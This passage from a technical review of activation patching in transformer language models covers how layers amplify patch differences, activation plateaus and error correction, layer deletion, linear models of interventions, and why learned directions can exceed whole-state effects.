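| Power iteration on one layer | Tens of passes through that layer | Finding layers that can amplify strongly |
| Power iteration from the site to the last layer | Tens of passes through the later layers | Estimating the worst case for small patches |
| Full Jacobian | Thousands of backward passes per layer and input | Counting the directions that a network amplifies |
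| Random noise | A few dozen forward passes | Comparing the average sensitivity of models or sites |
| Recording the patch difference | Two forward passes | Explaining the effect of one patch |

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, measured differences this way in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model. They changed states that typically had a length of 15 to 25, either by rotating them in a random direction or by making them longer or shorter. Both kinds of change had length 5. At the last layer, the difference had length 123.8 for the rotations and 38.9 for the changes in length, which they report as amplification by factors of 24.8 and 7.8.

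Those factors overstate the growth of a single patch, because the experiment inserted a fresh change at every layer from 8 to 15. Over the eight layers after layer 15, with no new changes inserted, the differences grew 3.4-fold (from 35.9 to 123.8) and 3.1-fold (from 12.7 to 38.9). Most of the gap between the two kinds of change arose during the insertions.

Rounding can also create differences. In *Chaos in reason*, once the inserted difference was small enough, shrinking it further no longer reduced the later difference, which stayed at a level that matched 16-bit rounding. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) repeated a measurement of small activation differences, this time in 32-bit precision, and the typical result fell to between 14 and 23 percent of its 16-bit value. Zhu's quantity combines four nearly equal states, which makes it more sensitive to rounding than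 a difference between two runs, but measuring small differences in 32-bit precision is still safer. Running a prompt twice with no patch should give a difference of exactly zero, but Zhu points out that this only confirms the computation is repeatable. It doesn't show how small a difference the measurement can resolve.

### Average sensitivity from random noise

Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, measures average amplification using forward passes alone. The method adds random noise to every weight matrix and activation, in proportion to the typical size of its entries, and records how far the output probabilities move. If $\eta$ is the relative size of the noise, $p$ the original distribution and $\tilde p$ the noisy one, the amplification is

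$$G = \lim_{\eta \to 0} \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For small changes, twice its value is the variance of the logit changes across tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities the same, so it correctly counts as no change. The plain length of the logit change counts all tokens equally, however unlikely they are. Tarawneh considers that version meaningless for language models with about 50,000 possible tokens.

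The square of $G$ is the sum of the contributions from each site that receives noise, so a researcher can measure the sensitivity of one site by adding noise only there. Different noise levels should give the same $G$. If they don't, the noise is too large for the Jacobian to describe its effect. Two small pretrained Pythia models failed this check.

In trained networks without skip connections, $G$ grew roughly as the square root of the number of layers, with measured exponents of 0.51 and 0.47 at two widths. We would expect this if noise from every layer reached the output at about the same relative size. Adding layers would then add sources of noise, but noise from each source would not grow exponentially on its way to the output.

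### Worst-case gains in Pythia

Farid measured top gains in two Pythia models during training, the 6-layer Pythia-70M and the 12-layer Pythia-160M. The measurements used eight prompts, each with a context of 16 tokens, and treated the residual streams of all 16 tokens as one state. Farid's relative exponent describes single layers and corrects for the growth of the state. The whole-stack exponent is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent of all the layers together. Coherence compares the logarithm of the layers' joint top gain with what the product bound allows.

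| | Pythia-70M, before → after training | Pythia-160M, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean relative exponent per layer | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
| Whole-stack exponent | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.67 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.22 |

An exponent of 2.17 means that a typical layer of the trained 160M model can amplify a small difference, relative to the state, by a factor of about 8.8, compared with 1.8 before training. The whole-stack exponent changed much less. In the 70M model, it settled within the first 3 percent of training, while single-layer exponents were still rising at the last checkpoint.

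For the 160M model, multiplying 0.58 by 12 gives 6.96, so the whole network can make a small difference $e^{6.96}$, or about 1,050, times as long in the worst direction. Dividing 6.96 by the coherence of 0.22 gives 31.6, so the product of the separate layer gains is $e^{31.6}$, or about $5 \times 10^{13}$. This product bound is more than ten billion times the whole network's gain.

The thousandfold figure does not correct for the growth of the state. *LayerRoPE* reports that states often grow by several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the final layers. Farid's figures allow a rough correction. The twelve relative exponents add up to 26.0, which is 5.6 less than the uncorrected sum of 31.6, so the state must have become about $e^{5.6}$, or 270, times as long. Dividing 1,050 by 270 leaves a relative gain of about 4 over the whole network. Because the published figures are rounded,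 the true value could be from about 1.4 to 10.

If one token has a very long vector, it could dominate the length of the combined state, and this correction would then make differences at the other tokens look smaller than they are.

### The few directions that Llama, OLMo and Gemma amplify

Fernando and Guitchounts computed full Jacobians, which show how many directions a network amplifies, whereas a top singular value does not. They used the state of the last token in each of 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For Llama 3.1 8B, this meant computing 32,000 matrices, each with nearly 17 million entries.

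In Llama's middle layers, 17 to 30 percent of the eigenvalues had magnitudes above 1. Fernando and Guitchounts call these expanding modes. In all three models, about 98 percent of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, so the layers rotate differences as well as stretching or shrinking them. A patch difference can therefore point in a very different direction a few layers later.

To count the directions that matter from one end of the network to the other, they multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers and computed the effective rank of the product,

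$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

Four equal singular values have an effective rank of 4, while the values 10, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective rank of about 1.2. Over all 32 layers of Llama, the effective rank is about seven out of 4,096, as mentioned earlier, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone. For Gemma 4 E4B, it was 5.9 over 42 layers.

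Training produces most of this narrowing, reducing the number of effective directions in OLMo from about 326 to about 42. The calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values of these products, so the figure for the untrained model is probably too low and the real narrowing even greater. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, since another calculation in the same paper gives 55.5 for the trained model. The narrowing also depends on the learned structure of the layers. When Fernando and Guitchounts replaced the non-normal part of Llama's Jacobians with random numbers of the same overall size, the effective rank rose to 216.

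A low effective rank does not mean that the network erases all other directions. Suppose that it makes differences 1,000 times as long in seven directions and 5 times as long in the other 4,089. The effective rank is only about 8, although every difference grows. The gain of a patch then depends on how much of its squared length lies in the seven favoured directions:

| Share in the seven directions | Gain |
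|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| 0.17 percent (average for a random difference) | 42 |
| Half | 707 |
| All | 1,000 |

Two patches of the same length at the same site could differ 200-fold in their effect on the final state. To see where a patch falls in this range, a researcher can compute one Jacobian-vector product along the patch difference and compare its gain with the top gain. The directions amplified most also depend on the site, because a patch at a later layer passes through fewer Jacobians. In Llama, the effective rank is much higher over the last layer than over the whole network, so patches in more directions can have a substantial effect there.

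### Which parts of a layer amplify

*Chaos in reason* measured the parts of a layer separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini.

The MLP's top gain was above 1 in every layer. Its average squared gain was also above 1 except in the first few layers, and both values rose towards the end of the network. A simple formula based on the sizes of the weight matrices and activations predicted the average well. The formula was least accurate in the second and third layers, where a few unusual tokens raised the measured average.

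In attention, a change to the input has two effects. It changes the vectors that tokens copy from one another, and it changes the attention weights, which determine how much each token copies from each of the others. If $X$ holds the token vectors, $A$ the attention weights and $W$ the combined weight matrices that transform the copied vectors, the change in the output is

$$\delta Y = A\,(\delta X)\,W + (\delta A)\,X\,W.$$

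The top gain of attention exceeded 1 in every layer and grew roughly as $\sqrt{N}$ with the number of tokens. Copying alone could cause such growth. If all $N$ tokens copied from the first one, a change to the first token would appear $N$ times, and the combined difference across all tokens would be $\sqrt{N}$ times as long, even if no single token changed more than the first. Top gains over a whole context are therefore hard to compare between prompts of different lengths.

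Normalisation removes part of a difference and divides the rest by $S$, the root-mean-square size of the state's entries. This shortens the rest when $S$ is above 1, but an $S$ of 0.1 makes it ten times as long. The paper says normalisation counteracts the growth from attention and the MLP, which is true only when $S$ is above 1. The skip connection passes the whole difference forward, including the part that normalisation removes.

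A layer's gain depends on the direction of the MLP's response as well as its length, so you can't find it by multiplying the gains of the parts. Suppose the MLP makes a difference in its normalised input 5 times as long, and $S$ is 10. Normalisation divides the difference by 10, so the MLP's response is half as long as the difference in the residual stream. The skip connection adds the original difference to this response, so the layer's gain is between 0.5, if the two point in opposite directions, and 1.5, if they point in the same direction.

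This helps explain why a difference does not necessarily grow in line with the gains of a layer's parts. When the researchers inserted a small difference at one token and followed it through complete layers, it grew quickly in the first few, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last few, even though the MLP's gains were rising in those last layers.

### Growth per layer in merged models

Zhu studied amplification in merged models, which researchers make by adding the weight changes of two fine-tuned models to their common base model. Let $h^{00}$ be a state in the base model, $h^{A0}$ and $h^{0B}$ the states with one weight change each, and $h^{AB}$ the state in the merged model. The cross-term,

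$$I = h^{AB} - h^{A0} - h^{0B} + h^{00},$$

is the part of the merged state that the two separate changes do not explain. In a merged version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cross-term became much larger than the sum of what the 28 layers created individually. In an exploratory analysis, Zhu estimated that it grew by a factor of about 1.19 per layer.

This differs from the gain of a patch because each layer also creates some new cross-term. Zhu separated the two effects and found that the existing cross-term grew by a factor of 1.08 per layer in the network's later layers, and by 1.14 in Llama-3.2-1B. Over 28 layers, a gain of 1.19 per layer would compound to about 130, and a gain of 1.08 to about 9.

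In another experiment, closer to patching, Zhu shifted the merged model's residual stream at layer 8, 14 or 20 and measured the difference at the end of the network. The differences became 1.1 to 3.1 times as long, but the residual stream itself became 2.5 to 4.7 times as long. Relative to the residual stream, a difference inserted at layer 8 ended at 0.26 to 0.53 times its original size, while one inserted at layer 20 ended at 0.79 to 1.02 times.

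Random differences shrank about twice as much as differences built from the models' own states. This fits the idea that there are a few favoured directions, which real activation differences overlap more than random ones do. Measuring gain with random noise can therefore underestimate the gain of a real swap.

### Why the measurements disagree

The largest and smallest of these results measure different things. The thousandfold growth in Pythia-160M is an absolute gain in the worst direction, while the loss of about three quarters in the merged model is a relative gain in a random direction. Correcting only for the growth of the state reduces the Pythia figure to about 4.

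Fernando and Guitchounts's finding that most modes in Llama's middle layers do not expand can also be compatible with Farid's finding that every Pythia layer can stretch a difference, because they used different measures. Fernando and Guitchounts computed the eigenvalues of a Jacobian averaged over 1,000 passages, whereas Farid computed top singular values for each prompt. A non-normal layer can have small eigenvalues and a large top singular value. Averaging can also hide growth. If a layer multiplies a difference by 1.5 on one prompt and by 0.5 on another, the average Jacobian leaves it unchanged.

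The measurements also differ in whether they include changes that move between tokens. Fernando and Guitchounts passed the last token's state through each layer on its own, so their Jacobians leave these changes out. This is a serious limitation for causal tracing, where the patched token is often the subject of the sentence and the prediction comes from the last token. In that case, the patch can affect the prediction only through attention between tokens. Farid's measurements on 16 tokens and the attention measurements in *Chaos in reason* include changes that move between tokens.

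Some studies also leave out the skip connection. *Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers* (Vo and Tong, 2025) measured attention and the MLP in GPT-2 without it. The top gains were typically 15 to 45 in the middle layers and higher in the first and last layers. Adding the skip connection to either part would change its top gain by at most 1, so the omission hardly affects these numbers. It matters much more for a direction that the part ignores, which has a gain of 0 without the skip connection and 1 with it. The average gain over all directions, measured without the skip connection, can therefore be far below 1 even when the complete layer preserves most differences.

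Studies can disagree even when they define amplification the same way. Vardhan and Teja found that differences in Pythia-410M more than tripled in length over the last eight layers, while *Chaos in reason* reports differences that shrank near the end. Both studies measured absolute length, but they used different models and different sizes of change. Vardhan and Teja's changes were 20 to 30 percent of the state's length, while those in *Chaos in reason* were tiny. A researcher comparing such curves should also check whether the last saved state comes before or after the final normalisation, which can greatly change its length.

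## Why a full swap differs from a small nudge

A swap inserts the whole difference between two prompts' activations, and the Jacobian can change considerably over that distance. The effect of the swap can therefore be much larger or smaller than the estimate from the Jacobian at the unpatched state.

### Scaling the patch difference

To find out how far a swap departs from the linear prediction, a researcher can insert only part of it. If $h$ is the receiving run's activation at the site and $\delta$ is the patch difference, the test inserts

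$$h + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

for a range of values of $\alpha$, such as 50 evenly spaced ones. Each value takes one forward pass. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and $\alpha = 1$ is the full swap. Let $d(\alpha)$ be the distance between the final states with and without the patch. If the later layers respond linearly, $d(\alpha)$ is a straight line through the origin. If the curve starts almost flat and then jumps, the Jacobian at the unpatched state underestimates the swap. If it rises steeply and then levels off, the Jacobian overestimates it.

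The same test works for a readout $y$, such as a logit difference. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, measure the departure from a straight line as

$$\eta(\alpha) = \frac{|\Delta y(\alpha) - \alpha\,y'(0)|}{|\alpha\,y'(0)|},$$

where $\Delta y$ is the measured change and $y'(0)$ is the slope near zero. They added vectors of increasing size to the residual streams of GPT-2-style models on prompts such as "The capital of Spain is". For two directions at one site in layer 7, $\eta$ stayed mostly below 0.2 over the range they plotted. At some other sites, the response departed strongly from the line. A large $\eta$ can also arise because the slope is close to zero, so they recommend checking the absolute error too.

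The straight path between two activations passes through shorter vectors. If the activations have equal lengths and are at right angles, the midpoint is only 71 percent as long, and normalisation there makes the next layer 1.41 times as responsive to a given difference. Researchers can avoid this by rotating the activation at constant length. A norm-matched rotation by an angle $\theta$ inserts

$$h(\theta) = \cos\theta\;h + \sin\theta\;\|h\|\,u,$$

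where $u$ is a vector of length 1 at a right angle to $h$.

### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated GPT-2 small's residual stream in random directions after the first layer, at the last token of ten-token texts. The model's output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started instead from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change immediately. The region around a real activation where the output barely changes is called an activation plateau.

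Their main measure, the KL divergence, exaggerates the flatness. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change in the logits, so even in a perfectly linear network a 10-degree rotation would produce only about a fifteenth of the divergence of a 40-degree one. The contrast with artificial activations is better evidence, because both kinds of activation are compared using the same measure. The contrast also appeared in the plain distance between late-layer states.

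*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports the scaling test on OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". As the last token's activation moved from its value in one prompt to its value in the other, the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. For prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate.

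Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, so the plateaus are mostly learned. Patching after layer 7 instead of layer 1 gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

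These curves are evidence against the view that a deep network turns any small change into a large one. They don't show that small changes shrink in absolute terms, because each curve gives distances relative to that of the full swap. Suppose a full swap inserts a difference of length 10, which grows to 100 by the last layer. On a plateau, a tenth of the swap might cause only 2 percent of that final distance. Its length would then double from 1 to 2, while the full swap's grows tenfold. If the residual stream became five times as long over the same layers, the smaller difference would shrink to 0.4 times its original size relative to the stream, and the full swap's would double.

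### How layers produce plateaus

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, tracked these curves through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer made the plateaus flatter and the jump between them sharper, so the shape depended mainly on the number of layers between the patch and the measurement. The plateaus disappeared when they fixed the MLP outputs at their average over the whole path, but fixing the attention outputs had little effect. A version of the model without LayerNorm also had plateaus, although its developers had made it from a model trained with LayerNorm.

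The MLP Jacobians were largest near the jump. Shinkle and Heimersheim propose that this happens at about the same point in every layer and that the effects multiply. A simple function shows how. Let the state be a single number, 0 in the receiving run and 1 in the source run, and let every layer compute

$$F(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3.$$

This function leaves 0 and 1 where they are and pushes every number between them towards the nearer end.

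| Inserted difference | After one layer | After five layers | Gain over five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | below 0.001 | about 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.028 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.972 | 1.62 |
| 1 (full swap) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The slope of $F$ is 0 at both ends and 1.5 in the middle. A tiny change to a state at 0.5 therefore grows 7.6-fold over five layers, while a tiny change to either real state disappears. Estimating the effect of the full swap from the Jacobian at the unpatched state would therefore give zero. The average Jacobian along the path is 1, which gives the correct answer.

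Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and Shinkle and Heimersheim measured the overall size of each Jacobian, not its gain along the path. Their explanation fits the curves, but they haven't shown that the gain in the relevant direction follows this pattern.

States can also return towards their usual path after a large displacement. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved residual-stream states to other points in a low-dimensional projection and let the model continue. The states returned most reliably when they were moved in the middle layers.

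*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* found that in five of the seven model families it examined, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. Doubling the previous layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. This correction began to weaken once the contribution exceeded twice its normal size, so a large patch may overcome a correction that a small one does not.

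In Llama 3.1 8B, the response of such a layer partly opposed a small change in about 3,000 of 4,096 perpendicular directions. A layer can partly oppose a difference and still lengthen it. For example, if it cancels 30 percent of the difference and adds a component at a right angle that is 0.9 times the original length, the result is 1.14 times the original length. Partial opposition also can't be the general cause of plateaus, because GPT-2 has plateaus without it.

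### Plateaus are narrower along meaningful directions

Researchers often assume that a model represents a concept, such as gender or the language of a text, as a direction in its activations. Such a direction is called a feature. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether plateaus have a special shape along these directions.

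They rotated the last token's residual stream at layer 2 and measured how far the state moved at the second-to-last layer. For each direction, they took the median over 30 short web texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance exceeds a threshold. When comparing two directions, they set the threshold at half the largest distance the less responsive one could produce, so both would cross it.

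They then rotated towards mixtures of the two directions. Let $x$ and $y$ be the parts of the change along each direction when the plateau breaks, each divided by the amount needed to break it along that direction alone. They fitted these points to a superellipse,

$$x^p + y^p = 1.$$

If $p = 2$, the points form a circle, and only the total size of the change matters. If $p$ is above 2, a mixture of the two directions has to be larger than a change along either one alone to break the plateau. An even mixture has to be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large, which is 1.05 for $p = 2.3$ and 1.12 for $p = 3$. If $p$ were infinite, the plateau would break only when one of the two parts reached its own threshold, and the factor would be 1.41.

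The researchers compared six types of direction in Gemma-2-9B. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO directions come from a search for changes with the largest downstream effect. Sparse autoencoder directions come from separate networks that break activations into many candidate features. PCA directions are those along which activations vary most. The last two types are random directions and average differences between unrelated texts.

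| Type of direction | Median $p$ | Mean $p$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| PCA | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

The contrastive result is the most secure, while the interval for MELBO almost reaches 2. When the researchers gradually turned contrastive directions towards random ones, $p$ fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The contrastive result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, and when they changed the layers, the threshold, the texts or the measure of distance. The mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all these variations.

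They also tried the method on a toy model with known features, a two-layer network that removes noise from its input. It has 1,024 neurons and handles 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. The exponent $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 along the true feature directions, 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, and 2 along random directions. The true exponent in language models could therefore be higher than 2.3 if contrastive directions only approximate the model's features, but the toy model is too different from a language model for us to estimate how much higher.

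### Random noise can understate a swap

The exponent compares pure directions with their mixtures, but does not measure how soon the plateau breaks along a pure direction. *Finding features in Transformers* (2026) measured this directly in an earlier experiment by rotating activations in three models along contrastive directions, for example from English to Mandarin or from Python to Haskell. The plateau broke at much smaller angles along these directions than along differences between random texts. In Qwen3, rotating activations about 20 degrees towards Mandarin made about 80 percent of the output tokens Mandarin.

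The same experiment found that sparse autoencoder directions behaved much like random ones. Despite the apparent conflict, this can be consistent with the exponent of 2.28, because the exponent is calculated after rescaling each direction by its own plateau-breaking angle. Even if two directions each need a large angle to break the plateau, their mixture can need a larger one.

Random noise can therefore understate the effect of a real swap, as Zhu's measurements in merged models also suggested. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that noise spread evenly over all directions had much less effect than noise with the covariance of real activations.

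Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in the 2024 plateau experiments. Heimersheim and Mendel had reported that moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it towards a random one. Both movements subtract the original activation, and this subtraction itself has a strong effect. When Lee and Heimersheim used directions that left out the original activation, the difference between real and random targets nearly disappeared. Heimersheim has since said he is less confident in the earlier result, but the flaw does not affect the plateaus themselves.

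In patching, a swap subtracts the receiving run's activation and adds the source run's. Added noise leaves the original activation in place, which is another reason it may have less effect than a swap of equal length.

### Error correction and other explanations

Heimersheim and Mendel explain plateaus with superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference could build up from layer to layer unless the network removes it, a process they call error correction. They assume an activation contains roughly 100 active features out of about 20,000. A random change spreads thinly over many inactive features, and a threshold on each feature could remove it. A change concentrated on a few features would cross their thresholds at a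 smaller size.

Lawrence Chan argued in the comments on their report that plateaus do not require superposition. Many slightly different inputs should produce the same output, so a model that performs well must tolerate small variations around real activations. If the model also reads information along particular directions, a random change will mostly fall outside those directions, while a change along one of them will have a large effect.

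Heimersheim agreed that the experiments couldn't tell whether a network uses superposition. He objected that Chan's account explains why a good model should be insensitive to small changes, but not how its layers achieve this. In a quick test, he changed the activation at layer 12 instead of layer 2, and the difference between real and random directions disappeared. This suggests that the layers in between produce the difference, not the final conversion into probabilities. He still thought some form of error correction was needed, but not necessarily the form that superposition theory predicts.

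The later finding that $p$ exceeds 2 narrows the possible explanations. In a linear network, the squared distance downstream is a quadratic function of the change. A single pair of directions can still give a $p$ above 2 if their effects partly cancel, but there is no obvious reason why this would happen on average across hundreds of pairs. Thresholds on individual directions would explain the result, but a network without superposition could also have such thresholds.

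Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also argue for superposition from the number of features. A quadratic response can't favour more directions than the state has dimensions, so a network with more features than dimensions needs a $p$ above 2 to treat them all specially. This shows that a high $p$ would be useful in such a network, but not that superposition caused it. They also consider whether ordinary activations lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface and layers push states back onto it. In preliminary work, a search for the directions with the highest $p$ found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

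### Deleting and exchanging whole layers

Deleting a layer is a large intervention because it removes everything the layer would have added at every token. In standard patching notation, the patch difference is the negative of the layer's contribution.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and exchanged neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy unless the first layer was deleted or moved, which ruined the predictions. Exchanging the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) likewise found that deleting any single layer except the first barely reduced the model's ability to predict text.

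In the middle layers, exchanging two neighbouring layers did less damage than deleting one. Garcia's comparison of exchanging layers with overwriting them is consistent with this. Lad and colleagues suggest that skip connections create many short paths through the network, so no single layer is essential to most predictions. Other parts can also compensate for a missing one, as when backup heads take over from a removed attention head.

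These experiments show that later layers can absorb even a large change. But the results are averaged over ordinary text, much of which is easy to predict, so a model can keep most of its accuracy and still lose the particular fact or skill that a patching experiment examines.

### How well linear models predict interventions

Despite the plateaus, linear approximations can predict the effects of some interventions very accurately. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) built a linear model of how a change at the last token passes through GPT-2. The model tracks only 32 dimensions per layer and holds the states of all other tokens fixed. They used it to predict how strongly a small push along a concept direction, such as toxicity or sentiment, would affect the final state if inserted at each layer, and then made the same pushes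 in the real network.

The average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects across layers was 0.77 in GPT-2 small, 0.81 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.995 in GPT-2 Large. The linear model could also be used to calculate how to spread an intervention over several layers. Intervening equally at every layer often took two to five times as much energy as the calculated distribution to achieve the same effect.

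So larger models were easier to approximate linearly, even though Janiak and colleagues found sharper jumps in them. Both results can hold if the response within a plateau is nearly linear, with a gentle slope, while the boundaries between plateaus are steeper in larger models. The main comparison used pushes of size only 0.1, so these correlations don't show that the linear model could predict a full swap.

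A linear model built for one prompt may partly apply to similar ones. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compared Jacobians from related prompts, such as prompts about dogs, in Gemma-2-2B. The overlap between their strongest directions reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle ones.

### Large top gains and flat responses

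A random rotation has very little of its length in the most amplified directions, so the large top gains Farid measured in Pythia are consistent with the plateaus. A contrastive direction or a real swap may have more of its length there, which would help explain why it leaves the plateau sooner.

The top gain may also hold only over a very short distance. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) measured how far an input can move before the Jacobian stops predicting the response. It studied image encoders, networks that turn pictures into vectors. The prediction failed soonest along the direction with the largest gain, and for most images it failed at changes smaller than those researchers use in practice. If language models behave similarly, a small difference might grow tenfold at first and then level off, leaving a full swap with a much smaller gain.

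A swap can also have a larger gain than the top gain at the unpatched state. This can happen when the swap crosses the boundary of a plateau and passes through states where the Jacobian is much larger than at the start, as in the example with $F$. To look for such a boundary, a researcher can run the scaling test and then compute the gain along the patch difference at several points on the path, especially where the curve is steepest.

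## Choosing what to swap in: whole states, learned directions and reconstructions

A swap can insert a whole state from the source run, only the part of it along one direction, or a reconstruction made by a separately trained network. These choices differ in whether the later layers receive states that the model could have produced without the swap.

### Swapping every state at a complete cut

Amplification cannot distort the result when a patch replaces everything that the rest of the computation depends on. A set of sites is a complete cut if every path from the changed input to the output passes through it. The residual streams of all tokens after one layer are an example. Let $s$ be the states at the cut in the receiving run, $s'$ those in the source run, and $g$ everything the network computes from the cut onwards. Then

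$$\begin{aligned} y_{\text{patched}} &= g(s') = y_{\text{source}}, \\ y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{receiving}} &= y_{\text{source}} - y_{\text{receiving}}. \end{aligned}$$

The argument does not use a Jacobian. If the later layers make the patch difference 1,000 times as long, they lengthen the difference between the two unpatched runs by the same factor.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove this identity in *Whose Effect Is It?* and state its conditions. The two prompts need the same number of tokens in matching positions, and each layer may depend only on the previous layer's output states. The last token's state after the final layer is also a complete cut, because only the final normalisation and the conversion into logits follow. The guarantee covers the next-token prediction but not longer generated text, because each new token also passes through the early layers, where it attends to states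 that the patch did not change.

Every layer has a complete cut, so this swap gives a recovery score of exactly 1 at every depth and can't show where the network computes its answer. It is still a good test of the code, because a score that differs from 1 by more than rounding error means there is a bug or a path that bypasses the patched sites.

### Why smaller swaps create mixed states

Patching one token leaves the other tokens' activations as they were in the receiving run. Later layers then combine activations from two prompts, and the result may match neither run. Patching one head's output or one direction creates a similar mixture within a single token's vector. The effect then depends partly on how the inserted part interacts with the rest.

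Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a movie review given to the model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The positive and negative versions differ in two words, an adjective and a verb. Patching either word's state alone after layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the other word still carried the original sentiment.

The effect of a mixed state can also exceed the full difference between the runs. On the same kind of review in Pythia-410M, patching the states of both words recovered 120 percent of the difference at layer 14 and 122 percent at layer 15. These were ordinary swaps of real activations. Pythia-410M was the only one of the seven models tested that went above 100 percent.

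### Learned directions that exceed the whole state

Researchers often want to swap one concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and leave the rest of the state alone. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction for this purpose. If $h$ is the receiving state, $\delta$ the patch difference and $d$ a direction of length 1, the swap inserts

$$h + (d \cdot \delta)\,d,$$

which transfers only the part of $\delta$ along $d$. Training adjusts $d$, but not the model, until the patched runs give the source prompt's answer.

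Tanyel and Ayvaz applied DAS to the last token's final state in the movie-review task. Swapping that whole state changes the logit difference by exactly the gap between the runs, but swapping only along the learned direction changed it 3.0 times as much. No transformer layers follow this state, so amplification by later layers can't explain the excess.

The explanation is geometric. Let $w$ be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the state, taken halfway between the two runs' states. To a first approximation, a swap along $d$ changes the logit difference by

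$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \delta).$$

These effects, summed over a full set of perpendicular directions, equal $w \cdot \delta$, the effect of swapping the whole state. Swapping one direction can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole state only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way.

Suppose $\delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Swapping the whole state has an effect of 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between $\delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and swapping only along the direction perpendicular to that has an effect of −0.207. The swap along the halfway direction moves the state by (0.854, 0.354), so it changes the second coordinate even though the two runs differ only in the first.

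If all prompt pairs share one gradient direction, the largest effect of a single direction, relative to the whole state, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the average patch difference. At 45 degrees this is 1.207, as in the example. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees, which gives about 3.3.

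The training objective determines how much of this excess appears. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the source answer becomes more probable, so a larger effect still lowers the loss after the patched run matches the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions at the final state for up to 90 tasks in each of 14 models. With cross-entropy, the effect exceeded that of patching the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. When they started from the same initial directions but used a squared-error loss with the full difference as its target, the effect ended a median of 3 percent from the whole-state effect.

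The whole-state effect may be too low because the prompts also differ in a second feature that works against the answer. In six grammar tasks, for example, the prompt pairs changed the subject noun as well as whether it was singular or plural. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only grammatical number changed, the excess remained about the same.

### How a learned direction can change attention

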